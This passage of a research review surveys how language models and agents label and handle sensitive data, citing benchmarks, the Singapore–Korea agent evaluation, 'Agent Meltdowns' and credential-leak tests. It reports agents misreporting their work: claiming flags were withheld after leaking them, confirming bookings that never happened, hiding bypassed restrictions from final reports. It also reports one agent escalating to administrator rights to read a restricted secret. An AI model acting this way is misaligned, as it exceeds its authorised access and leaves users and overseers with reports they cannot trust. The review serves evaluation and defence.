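Some of the benchmark's own labels were wrong. Two reviewers relabelled 200 of the test documents without seeing the original labels or the model's answers. Beam's labels had differed from the benchmark's on 25 of the 200, and the reviewers' labels matched Beam's on 15 of these. Those 15 are 7.5% of the sample, more than the 5% error rate implied by Beam's headline score. Dobrovolskyi puts Beam's accuracy after the corrections at 90.8% of 195 documents, although the ten errors he says remained would imply about 95%. With this much doubt about the labels, differences of a few percentage points between models mean little, but the gap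 between false positive rates of 2% and 63% is too large for label errors to explain.

### Newer models and disputed labels

The commercial models in that test date from 2025, but more recent ones still tend to flag too much. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 15 categories of information that people had told an AI assistant and later wanted it to forget, such as traumatic experiences. They then tested whether models could recognise these categories in 1,300 messages, some from real users and some synthetic. Three researchers decided whether each category applied to each message, which gave 19,500 decisions, about one in ten of them positive.

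Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94.4% of the positives and GPT-5.6 Luna found 93.1%, but about a third of each model's flags were wrong (precision was 66.4% and 64.4%). A false positive does little harm in this system, which only keeps flagged messages out of an assistant's memory. It would be a bigger problem if each flag sent a file to a human reviewer.

The models erred more often on cases where the researchers disagreed. Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positives and negatives that a model labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini scored 0.97 where all three researchers agreed and 0.66 where one dissented. In one such case, the researchers disagreed about whether a severe workplace injury counted as a traumatic experience. Some errors in benchmarks like these therefore come from disagreement about what a category includes, and a better model would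 not remove them.

People also disagree about how sensitive something is, even when they agree on what it is. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for detecting personal information in 25 languages. Two annotators checked 510 items and agreed with the benchmark on the type of information 99.1% of the time. For the sensitivity level (high, medium or low), agreement was 90.5%, but only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance agreement is high because a few answers are much more common than the rest.

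*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) found a similar problem when a model rated the sensitivity of 60 office tasks as low, medium or high. A human agreed with only 60% of the ratings. On review, the human was right in 17 of the 24 disputes, the model was right in six, and one was unclear. The researchers judged the ratings too subjective and left them out of their later measurements.

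Checks on real material are rarer. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to search posts written by AI agents for private details about the agents' owners, and human annotators then checked samples of its labels. They found that 463 of 600 flagged posts (77.2%) did reveal such details. High-confidence flags were right 88% of the time and medium-confidence flags 59%, so the confidence rating helped somewhat in deciding which flags to check first.

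The annotators also read 361 posts that the model had not flagged and found six disclosures, or 1.7%. At that rate, the model probably missed several hundred disclosures among the nearly 35,000 posts it did not flag.

### Choosing sensitive files from a list

In the tests so far, the model read at least part of each text. An agent that faces hundreds of files may instead decide from their names which ones to open or protect. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), a New York University study of malicious software that uses language models, measured this kind of decision. The result applies to any agent that sorts files.

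The team prepared 30 sets of 200 to 500 files, ten sets each for a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, which is a small computer that runs machinery. Each set contained ten sensitive files, drawn at random from a pool for that kind of machine. Two open-weight models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, selected files from a list as sensitive. The table shows the average share of the ten planted files that the models found.

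| Machine | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 78% | 83% |
| Company server | 72% | 78% |
| Industrial controller | 38% | 48% |

Raz and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of harm involved. On the computer and the server, the sensitive files held private information that obviously should not be made public. Many of their names also gave the contents away, such as `Family_SSN_List.csv` and `aws_accessKeys_prod.csv`. The controller's sensitive files included configuration files that the machine needs to run properly but that are not necessarily private. The researchers suggest that a model may have to read and reason about the contents of these files to recognise them as sensitive.

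This is plausible, but the study did not test it, since the models never made the same choice while able to see the files' contents. Another possible reason is that the files came from fixed pools, so a few names that the models always missed could have lowered the score in many of the controller sets. The models may also have taken "sensitive" to mean "private", and a clearer definition might have helped. The distinction matters to a defender because an agent that treats `safety_interlocks.json` as an ordinary file might allow someone to change or delete it.

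The figures that the study calls accuracy are recall, so a model that selected every file on the list would have scored 100%. The study does not report how many ordinary files the models also picked, so neither the false positive rate nor precision can be calculated.

Another table in the same paper, which gives success rates for each stage of the experiment, conflicts with these results. The text defines success at this stage as finding all ten sensitive files. The table lists the larger model's success rate as 100% on the personal computer, 90% on the server and 100% on the controller, and the smaller model's as 70% on each. But if a model finds all ten files in every run, its average recall must be 100%, not 48%. The table may instead count runs in which the model produced a usable list. The lower recall figures seem more reliable because the researchers discuss and explain them, but the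 conflict is a reason not to rely on the exact values.

Both models are also more than a year old and were far from the strongest available even then. Current models would probably find more of the files, but it is unknown whether they would still do so much worse on the controller.

### Government records

Governments label text as sensitive under written rules, which gives researchers real documents to test on. The rules can be hard to apply. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, for example, an agency may withhold text covered by the deliberative process privilege, which protects advice and opinions given before a decision so that officials can speak frankly. The privilege covers a suggestion that the president could announce a new child-care corps, but not an estimate of how many prisoners may be receiving benefits improperly, even if the estimate is embarrassing.

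In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 9B, on 4,502 sentences from the papers of two officials in the Clinton White House. Earlier researchers had labelled 29% of the sentences as privileged. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a cheap commercial model. Qwen3.5 9B is small enough to run on an agency's own hardware, which matters because agencies often can't send uncleared documents to an outside company.

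| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, one plain question | 45.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen, with reasoning steps and difficult examples | 80.0% | 54.2% |
| Qwen, the same with a critic and a judge added | 45.6% | 56.1% |
| Gemini, one plain question | 80.8% | 55.4% |
| BERT, trained on labelled sentences | 71.0% | 73.0% |

BERT is a much smaller and older kind of language model, and its figures come from the earlier researchers. The two settings with the highest recall still missed about a fifth of the privileged sentences, and nearly half of their flags were wrong. These results are far below the credential scores in the TorchSight test, although the models here are also smaller.

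Qwen's recall rose from 45.8% to 80.0% when the instructions explained the privilege, asked the model to reason in steps, and included five sentences of a kind it had previously got wrong. The same additions did not improve Gemini's results. An error rate therefore applies only to a model with the instructions used in the test, and an organisation that changes the instructions needs to measure it again.

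Larooij and Graus also tried having one copy of the model criticise another's answer, with a third copy acting as judge when they disagreed. This cancelled the gain in recall for Qwen and lowered recall by less than three percentage points for Gemini. The judge chose the critic's answer in 1,538 cases, which removed 611 false alarms and 476 correct flags, and added 129 correct flags and 322 wrong ones. Slightly fewer than half of these changes were improvements, which is no better than chance.

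The labels are limited because the annotators judged each sentence in isolation, while an official would read the whole document. Larooij and Graus also note that the privilege leaves room for interpretation. The sample is narrow, since it comes from the papers of two officials.

The US State Department's diplomatic cables are attractive as test data because they carry official classifications and WikiLeaks has published more than 250,000 of them. But Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, found that the text often revealed the classification. Some paragraphs opened with a code such as "(S)" for secret, some cables included a sentence stating their classification, and others carried a standard notice restricting distribution. This problem, called label leakage, lets a model score well by spotting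 the marking without learning what makes a cable sensitive.

The team measured the effect with logistic regression, a simple statistical method that assigns a weight to each word. It was 99.0% accurate on the raw cables but 86.3% accurate on a set of 16,000 cables with the markings removed, so its error rate was about 14 times as high. The best model on the cleaned set, a version of BERT, was 89.1% accurate and missed 13% of the sensitive cables.

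Some of that drop may have occurred because the researchers also adjusted the cleaned set to contain similar numbers of sensitive and non-sensitive cables. Models may also still be able to use length as another shortcut, since the typical sensitive cable had 276 words and the typical non-sensitive one had 64. The researchers report that classifying by length alone did much worse than any of their models, but they give no figure.

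All the models in this study were small classifiers trained for one job, so their scores do not show how an agent would perform. The warning about leakage still applies to tests of agents. For example, TorchSight's description of its "confidential" category includes documents with "TOP SECRET" markings, and Beam's perfect score in that category may be partly due to these markings. Relying on a marking is sensible in practice when there is one, but a high score on marked documents does not show how a model will treat a draft that has not been marked yet, or a paragraph copied from a classified report into an email.

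### Data that is sensitive because of its use or context

Language models are now fairly good at finding information that is sensitive in itself. Vats and colleagues sort information by level of sensitivity. The highest level includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, and the lowest covers details that reveal little on their own, such as a person's city or job title. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77% of the items at the highest level, GPT-4.1 found 74%, and Presidio, a widely used tool that relies mainly on fixed patterns and name recognition, found 7%. Both language models did worse at the lower levels.

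*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) contains 5,000 messages that never state a private fact but include two to four clues that together reveal it. In one example, a guest asks a host for a juice box by the bed, a fridge that stays cold and a list of the carbohydrates in each meal, which together suggest diabetes. Existing privacy detectors did poorly on these messages, and models small enough to run locally missed most of the groups of clues. Large commercial models did much better. After training on similar messages, a small model with 4 billion parameters beat the best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, so small models can learn this skill, at least for messages built in the same way.

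The clearest evidence on context comes from *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026), which tested six recent models on 105 synthetic documents from a clinic. For each document, a model chose one of seven sensitivity levels and listed the roles, such as doctor, nurse or billing specialist, that should have access. A fixed program then used these labels to accept or refuse 2,520 possible requests. With labels written by a person, the program should accept 259 requests and refuse the rest.

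The models matched the human's sensitivity level on 78% to 86% of documents but matched the list of roles exactly on 23% to 80%. GPT-5.4 matched the sensitivity level most often and the list of roles least often. With GPT-5.4's labels, the program refused 100 of the 259 legitimate requests and accepted nine improper ones. With Claude Sonnet 5's labels, it refused 34 legitimate requests but accepted 64 improper ones. The researchers traced every improper acceptance to the list of roles and none to the sensitivity level.

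One person wrote the correct lists, and a clinic could reasonably choose different ones, so the models may have been following a different policy rather than making mistakes. But a different policy would not explain why their decisions changed between identical requests. When the researchers gave each model the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed between runs, depending on the model. Taking a majority vote over the five runs did not reliably help. For Claude Sonnet 5, the vote allowed 66 improper requests, more than any single run.

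Thornton and colleagues also asked the models to judge 214 disclosures from court cases under HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the courts on 87.8% of them, but most were lawful or outside the law's scope. The model allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. The researchers conclude that a model can describe what a document contains, but an accountable person should decide who may receive it.

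In all these studies, models find obvious personal data more reliably than data that is sensitive because of its function or context. Credentials are a partial exception. A database password is sensitive because of what it does, yet the commercial models in the TorchSight test recognised nearly every document that contained one. Keys and passwords tend to have a distinctive format or an identifying word next to them, while a machine's safety settings, frank advice to a president, or a schedule that only one department may see often have neither.

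Most of these studies tested only one kind of data, each with its own models and scoring, so their results are hard to compare. Only Raz and colleagues compared private and operational files in a single experiment, and they used older models and left out false positives. Until someone repeats that comparison with current models that can read the files, a high score on personal data is weak evidence that an agent will recognise sensitive operational files, such as a configuration file that prevents a machine from injuring someone.

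## Agents handling sensitive data in simulated office tasks

Unlike a model in a labelling test, an agent doing office work rarely writes down a label. It decides whether to copy a line into an email, post it on a public page or leave it out, while trying to finish some other job. In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues), a joint test of how well agents make these choices.

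### How the institutes tested agents

The evaluation has 12 ordinary tasks, such as onboarding new employees, answering a customer about a late delivery and booking a flight. Nobody attacks the agent. The two institutes deliberately left sensitive material in the files, databases and mailboxes, alongside what the agent needs. Each institute designed six tasks and ran all 12 in a test environment it had built itself. Three large models, which Baek and colleagues identify only as A, B and C, attempted each task ten times in each environment, making 720 runs.

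A fourth model played the user, because agents often have to ask for missing details. The same model, with different instructions, judged the runs. Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria. Some concerned correctness, such as whether the agent scheduled a meeting for the right time. Others concerned safety, such as whether an email contained an API key, a code that gives a program access to a service. The judge could see the inputs of every tool call, so it could catch a password in a sent email even if the agent left it out of its closing summary.

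Baek and colleagues sort the possible failures into five types:

- Data awareness: the agent does not recognise something that is sensitive wherever it goes. In one onboarding task, the handover files contain passwords, health information and an API key.
- Audience awareness: the agent gives information to the wrong people. In a scheduling task, the notes from a meeting with another company include a reminder to consider suing that company.
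- Policy compliance: the agent breaks an explicit rule, such as a company policy on who may see salaries.
- Data minimisation: the agent retrieves or passes on more than the task needs, for example by including extra database fields in a summary.
- Access boundaries: the agent opens records or systems outside the task, like the assistant in *PrivacyPeek* that opened a file of server passwords.

The institutes chose data awareness, audience awareness and policy compliance before the tests, and added the other two after reading the agents' trajectories. Only data awareness resembles what TorchSight measures, which is how well a model labels a document in isolation. The other four types depend on who receives the information, which rules apply and what the job requires.

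One task can involve several types. In one of the Korean tasks, an agent passes a VIP customer's request to two outside partners. The partner that registers the contract may see its terms but not the customer's name, while the partner that delivers the goods may see the name and address but not the terms. The name therefore belongs in the message to the delivery partner but is a leak in the other, so any single label for it would be wrong for one of the messages.

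### Finishing the job and protecting the data

The institutes scored correctness and safety separately, because an agent can complete its task correctly while leaking data. The table shows the share of runs that met every correctness and safety criterion.

| Tasks | Environment | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | Singapore's | 16.7% | 58.3% | 23.3% |
| Singapore's six | Korea's | 15.0% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
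| Korea's six | Singapore's | 21.4% | 36.4% | 19.2% |
| Korea's six | Korea's | 20.0% | 31.7% | 18.3% |

Across all 703 runs that finished within the limits on length, about 27% were fully correct and safe.

The agents did much better on individual criteria. Depending on the model, tasks and environment, they met 74% to 94% of the correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria. But a run had about five safety criteria on average, and it failed if the agent missed even one. If an agent meets each of five criteria 88% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all five only 53% of the time. The real results were close to this. On Singapore's tasks in Korea's environment, Model A met 87.7% of the safety criteria, and 56.7% of its runs were fully safe.

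One of the widest gaps between correctness and safety came in a security task. The agent had to query a database of software vulnerabilities, file issues about them in a project tracker and write a summary report. During the task, it saw internal server addresses, network details, credentials and information on how to exploit the vulnerabilities. The issues and the report were public. The three models met between 97.1% and 100% of the correctness criteria, but only 10% of runs met every safety criterion.

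A single leaked server address could be enough to fail a run, so the failure rate does not mean that nine runs in ten published a password. In Korea's environment, agents met on average between 60.8% and 88.9% of the safety criteria on this task and a similar one, in which the agent copied build settings from a private code store to a public template. The security task is probably also hard because a useful vulnerability report needs some technical detail, so writing a more thorough report gives the agent more chances to leak sensitive data.

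Still, agents can sometimes complete a task correctly and handle the data safely. In the delivery task, a pushy customer demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent is not allowed to share. In Singapore's environment, Model B met 96.7% of the correctness criteria and all of the safety criteria on this task. Models A and C met every correctness criterion but had no fully safe runs.

Model B's results also show how much a score can depend on the test environment. On Singapore's six tasks, 58.3% of its runs were fully correct and safe in one environment and 35.0% in the other, although the tasks were nominally the same. Almost all of the difference came from correctness, since 100% and 98.3% of runs, respectively, were fully safe.

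### Runs that never reach the risky step

Baek and colleagues marked a safety criterion "not applicable" and left it out of the safety score when the agent had not taken the action that the criterion depended on. For example, an agent that never sends an email cannot leak health information by email. If the judge counted such runs as safe, the least capable agents would get the most undeserved credit.

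Leaving these criteria out does not fully solve the problem, because the score of an agent that often gets stuck is then based on the few risky steps it reached. The institutes therefore also reported how many criteria were not applicable. The highest share was 19.1%, for Model C on Korea's tasks in Korea's environment, where it also had its lowest correctness score. It met 80.2% of the remaining safety criteria. If the institutes had counted the inapplicable criteria as safe, its score would have been 84.0%.

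It can be hard to tell whether an agent has avoided a risk or never faced it. In one run, an agent had to summarise all the issues in a code project and redact anything sensitive, but it read only the issue titles, and the sensitive data was in the text below them. The judge model praised this as a protective measure, while the human reviewer marked the criterion not applicable because the run had not tested the agent's ability to redact. This disagreement was unusual, as the judge and the reviewers agreed on more than 95% of criteria in the sample that people checked.

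### Claims that the tool calls contradict

Baek and colleagues found several claim-action mismatches. They do not say how often these occurred, but they describe some runs in detail.

In one simulated task, an online shop's agent handled a refund request for faulty headphones. The shop's database gave the customer a "critical" risk level, a watchlist flag and notes about past refunds. The shop's policy required the agent to refer such cases to a supervisor without telling the customer about the flags. The agent worked this out, and its reasoning included a reminder not to share the flags. But it could not find a supervisor's email address, and it twice asked the customer for one.

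The agent next told the customer politely that the case needed special review, and then, in the same message, listed the risk level, the watchlist flag and the concerns about past refunds. Afterwards, it reported that it had informed the customer "without revealing internal risk flags". The leaked part reads like a note to a supervisor, so the agent may have written suitable text and sent it to the wrong person. Someone who read only the agent's reasoning and final report would have thought that it followed the policy.

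In the flight-booking task, an agent reached the payment page and clicked the button to pay. The browser tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot of the page to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then claimed to see a message that the payment was complete. A later snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and said it could see the reservation details. It then created two calendar events with a reservation number, flight numbers, times and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete, although nothing the browser tool had returned supported the confirmation.

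The same mistake led an agent in *MIRAGE-Bench* to send a password to the wrong colleague. The calendar entries made the problem worse because they turned an unsupported claim into a record that other people and programs could rely on.

Some agents also invented email addresses. In an onboarding task, they guessed a new employee's address from the company's name instead of looking it up in the database. The study lists eight such addresses for one employee. Six used a shortened form of the company's domain, one used the wrong ending and one was a misspelling. If someone else owns the domain, even a redacted email goes to a stranger. A check for passwords in the text would miss this error, but a program could catch it by comparing the address with the database.

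In a fourth case, an agent noted in its reasoning that it could not read or attach the employee handbook. Two steps later, it sent a welcome email saying that the handbook was attached. The judge model caught this because the tool call that sent the email had no attachment.

The test environment may have contributed to some of the errors in the booking task. After a booking website failed to load, one agent decided that it was in a test and created "mock reservation details" for the calendar. Such an agent might behave differently on a real website. The simulated user also introduced false information, inventing a confirmation number and flight times after one agent admitted that it could not find a reservation. Another agent refused to make up a booking and asked for the real details.

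### Recognising sensitive data and acting on it

The refund agent knew that the risk flags were confidential and disclosed them anyway. Other agents apparently did not realise that the information they were handling was sensitive in that setting. In a technical support task, agents had to email an engineer at the same company about a customer's problem, and some included the customer's private access tokens. They may have assumed that an internal email was safe, but the engineer did not need the tokens. In two other tasks, agents wrote public pages from internal records and left in customer details that they should have anonymised.

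These failures call for different remedies. Better instructions or training might help an agent that does not know that a token does not belong in an internal email. They would do less for the refund agent, which had already stated the right rule. A check on the outgoing message is more promising there, because it does not depend on the agent following its own reasoning. A trajectory does not always show which kind of failure occurred. When the agents in the delivery task gave in to the pushy customer, they could have forgotten the rule or knowingly ignored it.

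Baek and colleagues reviewed a tenth of the trajectories and concluded that agents usually recognised clearly sensitive data, such as passwords and API keys. Most of the leaks they describe happened when a user pushed for information or when the sensitivity of the data depended on context. This agrees with Thornton and colleagues' tests on clinic documents, where models judged the sensitivity of a document more reliably than who should see it.

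The low safety scores on the security and build-settings tasks complicate this conclusion, because both tasks involved passwords, keys or tokens. In the build-settings task, no model was fully safe in more than 10% of its runs. The published scores do not separate failures involving credentials from those involving less obvious items, such as server addresses. Agents usually recognise credentials, but that is not enough to infer that they reliably keep them out of public places.

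### Leakage tests in nine languages

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) reports on an earlier exercise that gives a rough idea of how many failures involve hallucination. Government-backed institutes from eight countries and the European Commission ran the tests. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages.

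The leakage part had 79 tasks in each language. In 29, the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In 25, the request was harmless but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to leak data or do other harm. The remaining 25 were ordinary requests with a risk that the user had not noticed. For example, an agent had to post messages from a file where one message contained a password, or send information to someone who shared a name with other contacts. The institutes tested a larger closed model and a smaller open one, and each model attempted every task once per language.

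Human annotators passed about 35% of the leakage runs. They failed agents that refused an ordinary request or could not carry it out, as well as those that leaked data, so the 65% failure rate is not the leak rate. About 30% of the ordinary English tasks ended in a technical failure. In the languages with published figures for ordinary leakage tasks, the larger model passed 52% to 72% of those tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller model passed 12% to 48%.

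The judgements were partly subjective. Australian annotators passed 12% of the smaller model's runs on ordinary English tasks, while Japanese annotators passed 28% of what were apparently the same 25 runs. The larger model's pass rates on these tasks were closer, at 72% and 68%.

The annotators also checked each run for hallucinations, such as invented tools or task details. At least 89% of runs were free of them for each model in each language, and in at least 84% the agent's reasoning, actions and final answer were consistent with one another. These figures combine the leakage and fraud tasks. Since far more than 11% of runs failed, most failures must have had other causes, such as obeying a harmful request or being unable to use a tool. (In the exercise's separate cybersecurity strand, hallucinations were much more common.)

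When agents did hallucinate, their errors resembled those in the Singapore–Korea evaluation. In Hindi and English, agents made up email addresses at a placeholder domain. In Mandarin, some reported steps for which they had made no tool call. The Korean annotators described two kinds of mismatch between judgement and action. Some agents warned that a task was harmful and then did it. Others started the harmful action and then refused the task in their final answer, so anyone reading only that answer would have thought they had done nothing.

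### Unsafe improvisation after ordinary errors

Several agents in the Singapore–Korea evaluation went wrong after an obstacle, such as a missing address, a failed web page or an unreadable file. In May 2026, Jha, Triedman and colleagues published *Agent Meltdowns*, an experiment on how agents respond to such obstacles. They define an accidental meltdown as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to an ordinary error, with no attacker involved.

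The team at Cornell University gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or analysing data at a web address, and then caused one of seven errors. On the agent's computer, a file or software was missing, the agent lacked permission to read a file, or a file required administrator rights. On the web, a page did not exist, a page was missing part of its content, or the site temporarily blocked further requests. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in four agent systems, which are the programs around a model that run its tool calls.

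A language model then classified what each agent did, using 13 categories that the researchers had refined by hand. These included searching places unrelated to the task, getting around access controls, contacting strangers and making false claims. Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (about 65%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. When the researchers applied the same method to 406 successful runs without an error, they found only one.

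The 65% figure includes behaviours that the agent planned or attempted without success. It also depends on the mix of errors, and a missing web page accounted for more than half of the runs with GPT-5, the model tested most. The figure covers only runs in which the agent met an error, so the rate in ordinary work would depend on how often files are missing and pages fail to load.

The local-file results are the most relevant to agents that handle sensitive data. When GPT-5 could not find the file it had to summarise, it read other files or records outside the scope of the task in 53 of 72 runs and disclosed private content in 29. On the two tasks with restricted files, it disclosed private content in 75 of 144 runs.

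This counts as unsafe under the categories because nobody had authorised the agent to go past the restriction, though one could object that the user had asked for the contents of the restricted file and that a person with administrator rights might reasonably use them. Some agents went much further than the request required. One that lacked permission to read a file searched the computer and discovered from a system log that it could obtain administrator rights. Instead of opening the file, it printed all the settings of the running environment, which included the secret value it was looking for and the researchers' own OpenAI key, and then gave the user the secret.

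Errors also led agents to misreport what they had read. One agent tried to download a data file from a page that did not exist. A search engine returned an ordinary web page instead, and the agent treated the page's code as the data. It forced the code into a table, calculated statistics, and presented the meaningless results as findings.

The number of these false or unsupported claims depended heavily on the agent system. The researchers counted 110 for GPT-5, which ran in all four systems, and 94 of them came from runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Changing the software around a model may therefore change how often the model makes such claims. Gurram found a similar effect for reports of tool calls that never happened.

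Agents mentioned only 51% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours in their final reports. Some of the unreported behaviours were plans that the agents never completed, but agents also left out 41% of the behaviours they carried out successfully. A user who relies on the final report would not learn about many of the files the agent had opened or the restrictions it had bypassed.

More capable models did not avoid these problems. Among OpenAI's models, five of the 13 behaviours became more common as capability increased, including searching outside the task and getting around access restrictions. Setting GPT-5 to reason for longer did not reduce the overall rate of these behaviours. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.8 showed at least one medium- or high-severity behaviour in 53 of 80 runs. It left 32% of these behaviours out of its final reports, a smaller share than the other models omitted.

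### Credentials carried from one task into another

In one of the Claude runs, the agent found a way around a network block and saved the steps in its long-term memory, where later sessions could read them. It told the user about the workaround but not that it had saved the steps. Sensitive information can also pass between tasks through long-term memory.

Niu, Qu and colleagues tested OpenClaw and two related systems in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (June 2026). These systems run continuously on a user's computer and keep files, credentials and notes available from one job to the next. Most of the 406 tasks involve an attacker, but some show how a credential can spread through ordinary requests.

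In 12 tasks, a conversation begins with a job that requires credentials, such as fixing a database connection. The user then asks for something unrelated, such as a guide for new employees that includes the database's address. The password is still in the text that the model reads, so the agent may copy it into the guide. The password was sensitive throughout, and the agent was right to read it for the repair, but reusing it in a guide that does not need it is an error.

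Credentials can also remain stored after a conversation ends. In 20 tasks, a user asks the agent to read a configuration file and save its main findings to memory. If the agent also saves the password, an innocent question weeks later could lead the agent to reveal it. In another 10 tasks, one agent writes credentials into a shared workspace, and a second agent retrieves them without knowing why they are there.

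To detect leaks, the researchers planted fake credentials, each with a unique string of characters, and used a program to search for those strings in nine places, including replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs. This method needs no judge model, but it would miss a credential that an agent had reworded or encoded.

The published text gives no separate leak rate for the 12 tasks in which credentials carry over within a conversation. These tasks belong to a group of 146 that test whether credentials cross a boundary, and some tasks in the group include instructions planted by an attacker. Across the group, the attack success rate ranged from 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.8% for GPT-5.4, and it also differed widely between the three systems.

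The lower figure seems to leave out many partial leaks, so it offers limited reassurance. A separate score measures the share of planted credentials that the agent exposed, giving more weight to the most damaging ones. By that measure, Opus 4.6 exposed about a third on both OpenClaw and NemoClaw, even though attacks on it succeeded in less than 10% of tasks. On SeClaw, the most restricted system, it exposed about 6%.

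SeClaw partly separates the information from different tasks, which should help in two groups of tasks, those involving carry-over within a conversation and those involving carry-over between agents. In these groups, the success rate of attacks on SeClaw was 14 percentage points lower than on OpenClaw, averaged over five models. The systems differ in other ways too, so the separation may not explain the whole difference.

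Credentials can also pass from one task to another through logs. All three systems hide recognised credentials on the user's screen but write them in full to a log file. If someone later asks the agent to explain what went wrong that morning, it may read the log and repeat a password that it had correctly kept out of its earlier reply.

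## Invented evidence and wrong verdicts in tests of security analysis

Security teams use language models to read code, system logs and descriptions of software flaws, and to decide which show a real problem. A model can report an attacker's address that is not in the code or raise an alarm over ordinary activity. It can also dismiss a real attack or a warning about a real flaw. Researchers have measured all these errors, but mostly in separate experiments with different models and scoring rules.

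### Invented network addresses

Analysts take apart malicious code to find traces such as the network addresses it contacts. They can then block those addresses and search for other machines that have contacted them. Attackers often disguise the addresses, and *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* tests whether models can still find them.

The researchers planted an address in each of 336 harmless JavaScript programs and made 12 disguised versions of each program, giving 4,368 files including the undisguised versions. Four of the disguises only changed how the code looked, for example by renaming variables or writing the address in Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. The other eight encrypted the address but left the key and decryption routine in the file. The researchers asked five models whether each file contained an address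 ("yes", "no" or "don't know") and, if so, what it was. The ground truth is reliable because the researchers planted the addresses themselves.

| Model | Invented answers, as a share of all queries | "Yes" answers with the right address | "Don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.11% | 99.7% | 94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.23% | 99.4% | 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8% | 87.7% | 0 |
| Grok-2 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
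| Command-R7B | 0% | 100% | 625 |

Of the addresses that Gemini did report, about one in eight was wrong.

One wrong address, 192.168.17.101, appeared 206 times and made up more than 90% of the invented answers. Nearly all of these must have come from Gemini, since Claude and GPT-4 Turbo together invented only about 15 answers. The address belongs to a private range used only inside local networks, so it can't identify a server on the internet. A security team that blocked it might cut off one of its own computers.

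The researchers suggest that models that cannot decode an address give a private one as a plausible default, but their totals point to a somewhat different explanation. Gemini answered "yes" to 38.5% of the queries, almost exactly the share of files that were not encrypted (five versions out of 13). Since it answered "yes" to all the unencrypted files, it can hardly ever have answered "yes" to an encrypted one. The wrong addresses therefore probably came from files that Gemini could partly decode, perhaps because it misread the same encoded text in the same way each time. This is an inference, because the study does not break the invented answers down by version. If it is right, a short program that decoded the text would have caught most of the errors.

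Missed addresses were far more common than invented ones. Every file contained an address, yet GPT-4 Turbo answered "no" about 2,600 times, mostly for encrypted files, and invented about ten answers. It could have said "don't know" but did so only 37 times. Because every file had an address, the test didn't measure how often a model would invent one for a file that has none. Most of the models date from 2024. Current agents can both read and run a decryption routine, so they would probably recover many of the encrypted addresses.

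### Invented results in hacking exercises

An agent that can run commands may still guess, though it has less need to. In the cybersecurity part of the international exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, government testers ran two open models, Model E and Model F, on "capture the flag" puzzles. The agent has to find a hidden string of text, the flag, for example by breaking weak encryption. Each model made ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from the Cybench benchmark.

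The testers counted any factually incorrect, misleading or unjustified information as a hallucination. The hallucination rate was 66.4% for Model E and 75.7% for Model F. It was 94.7% in failed runs and 47.8% in successful ones, so even a correct flag was weak evidence that the agent had described its work accurately.

Model F often submitted guesses, and it introduced one of them as "a long shot", so a reader would know how much weight to give that one. Model E's inventions were harder to spot because it presented them as results. It described hidden text supposedly revealed by a program called zsteg, which its machine did not have. In another run it reported the output of a calculation as `a390fd2a` when the correct output was `ac73dc29`.

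The agents also called tools that did not exist. Model F did so at least once in 33% of runs, usually calling a tool named "unknown". Model E did so in 2% of runs, using names such as "boring" and "person in charge". These calls do less damage than the zsteg claim because a call to a missing tool fails visibly.

The headline hallucination rates are hard to interpret. The two models' averages have a midpoint of about 71%, as do the averages for the two benchmarks and the two outcomes, which suggests that the testers gave failed and successful runs equal weight as groups, however many runs were in each. About nine in ten Cybench runs failed, so the share of all Cybench runs with a hallucination was probably closer to 90% than to the published 70%. When a language model scanned the Intercode runs for invented solutions only, it found them in a smaller share of runs, which the report calls a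 large minority. The testers warn that such scans produce both false positives and false negatives.

Hallucination could be a result of failure, if a stuck agent starts to guess, or a cause of it, if an agent relies on a result it invented. Faults in the test environment probably also contributed. In about half of the Intercode runs, the agent tried to open a file that was missing, damaged or in the wrong format. One puzzle's instructions referred to `encrypt.py` as `encrypt.txt`. Jha and colleagues found that obstacles like these often lead to false claims, but nobody tested whether they did in the Intercode runs.

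Both models are old, and they succeeded in only about one in ten of their attempts at Cybench. Current agents would get stuck less often, so their rates on the same puzzles should be lower.

An agent can also reach a false finding from real command output. In the talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) reported that agents searching for security flaws still produce false findings even when they can run commands to confirm them. In one case, a quoting mistake in a command led an agent to read the password file on its own machine. The file's contents were real, so a check would have to establish which machine the file came from to catch the error.

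### Attacks in system logs

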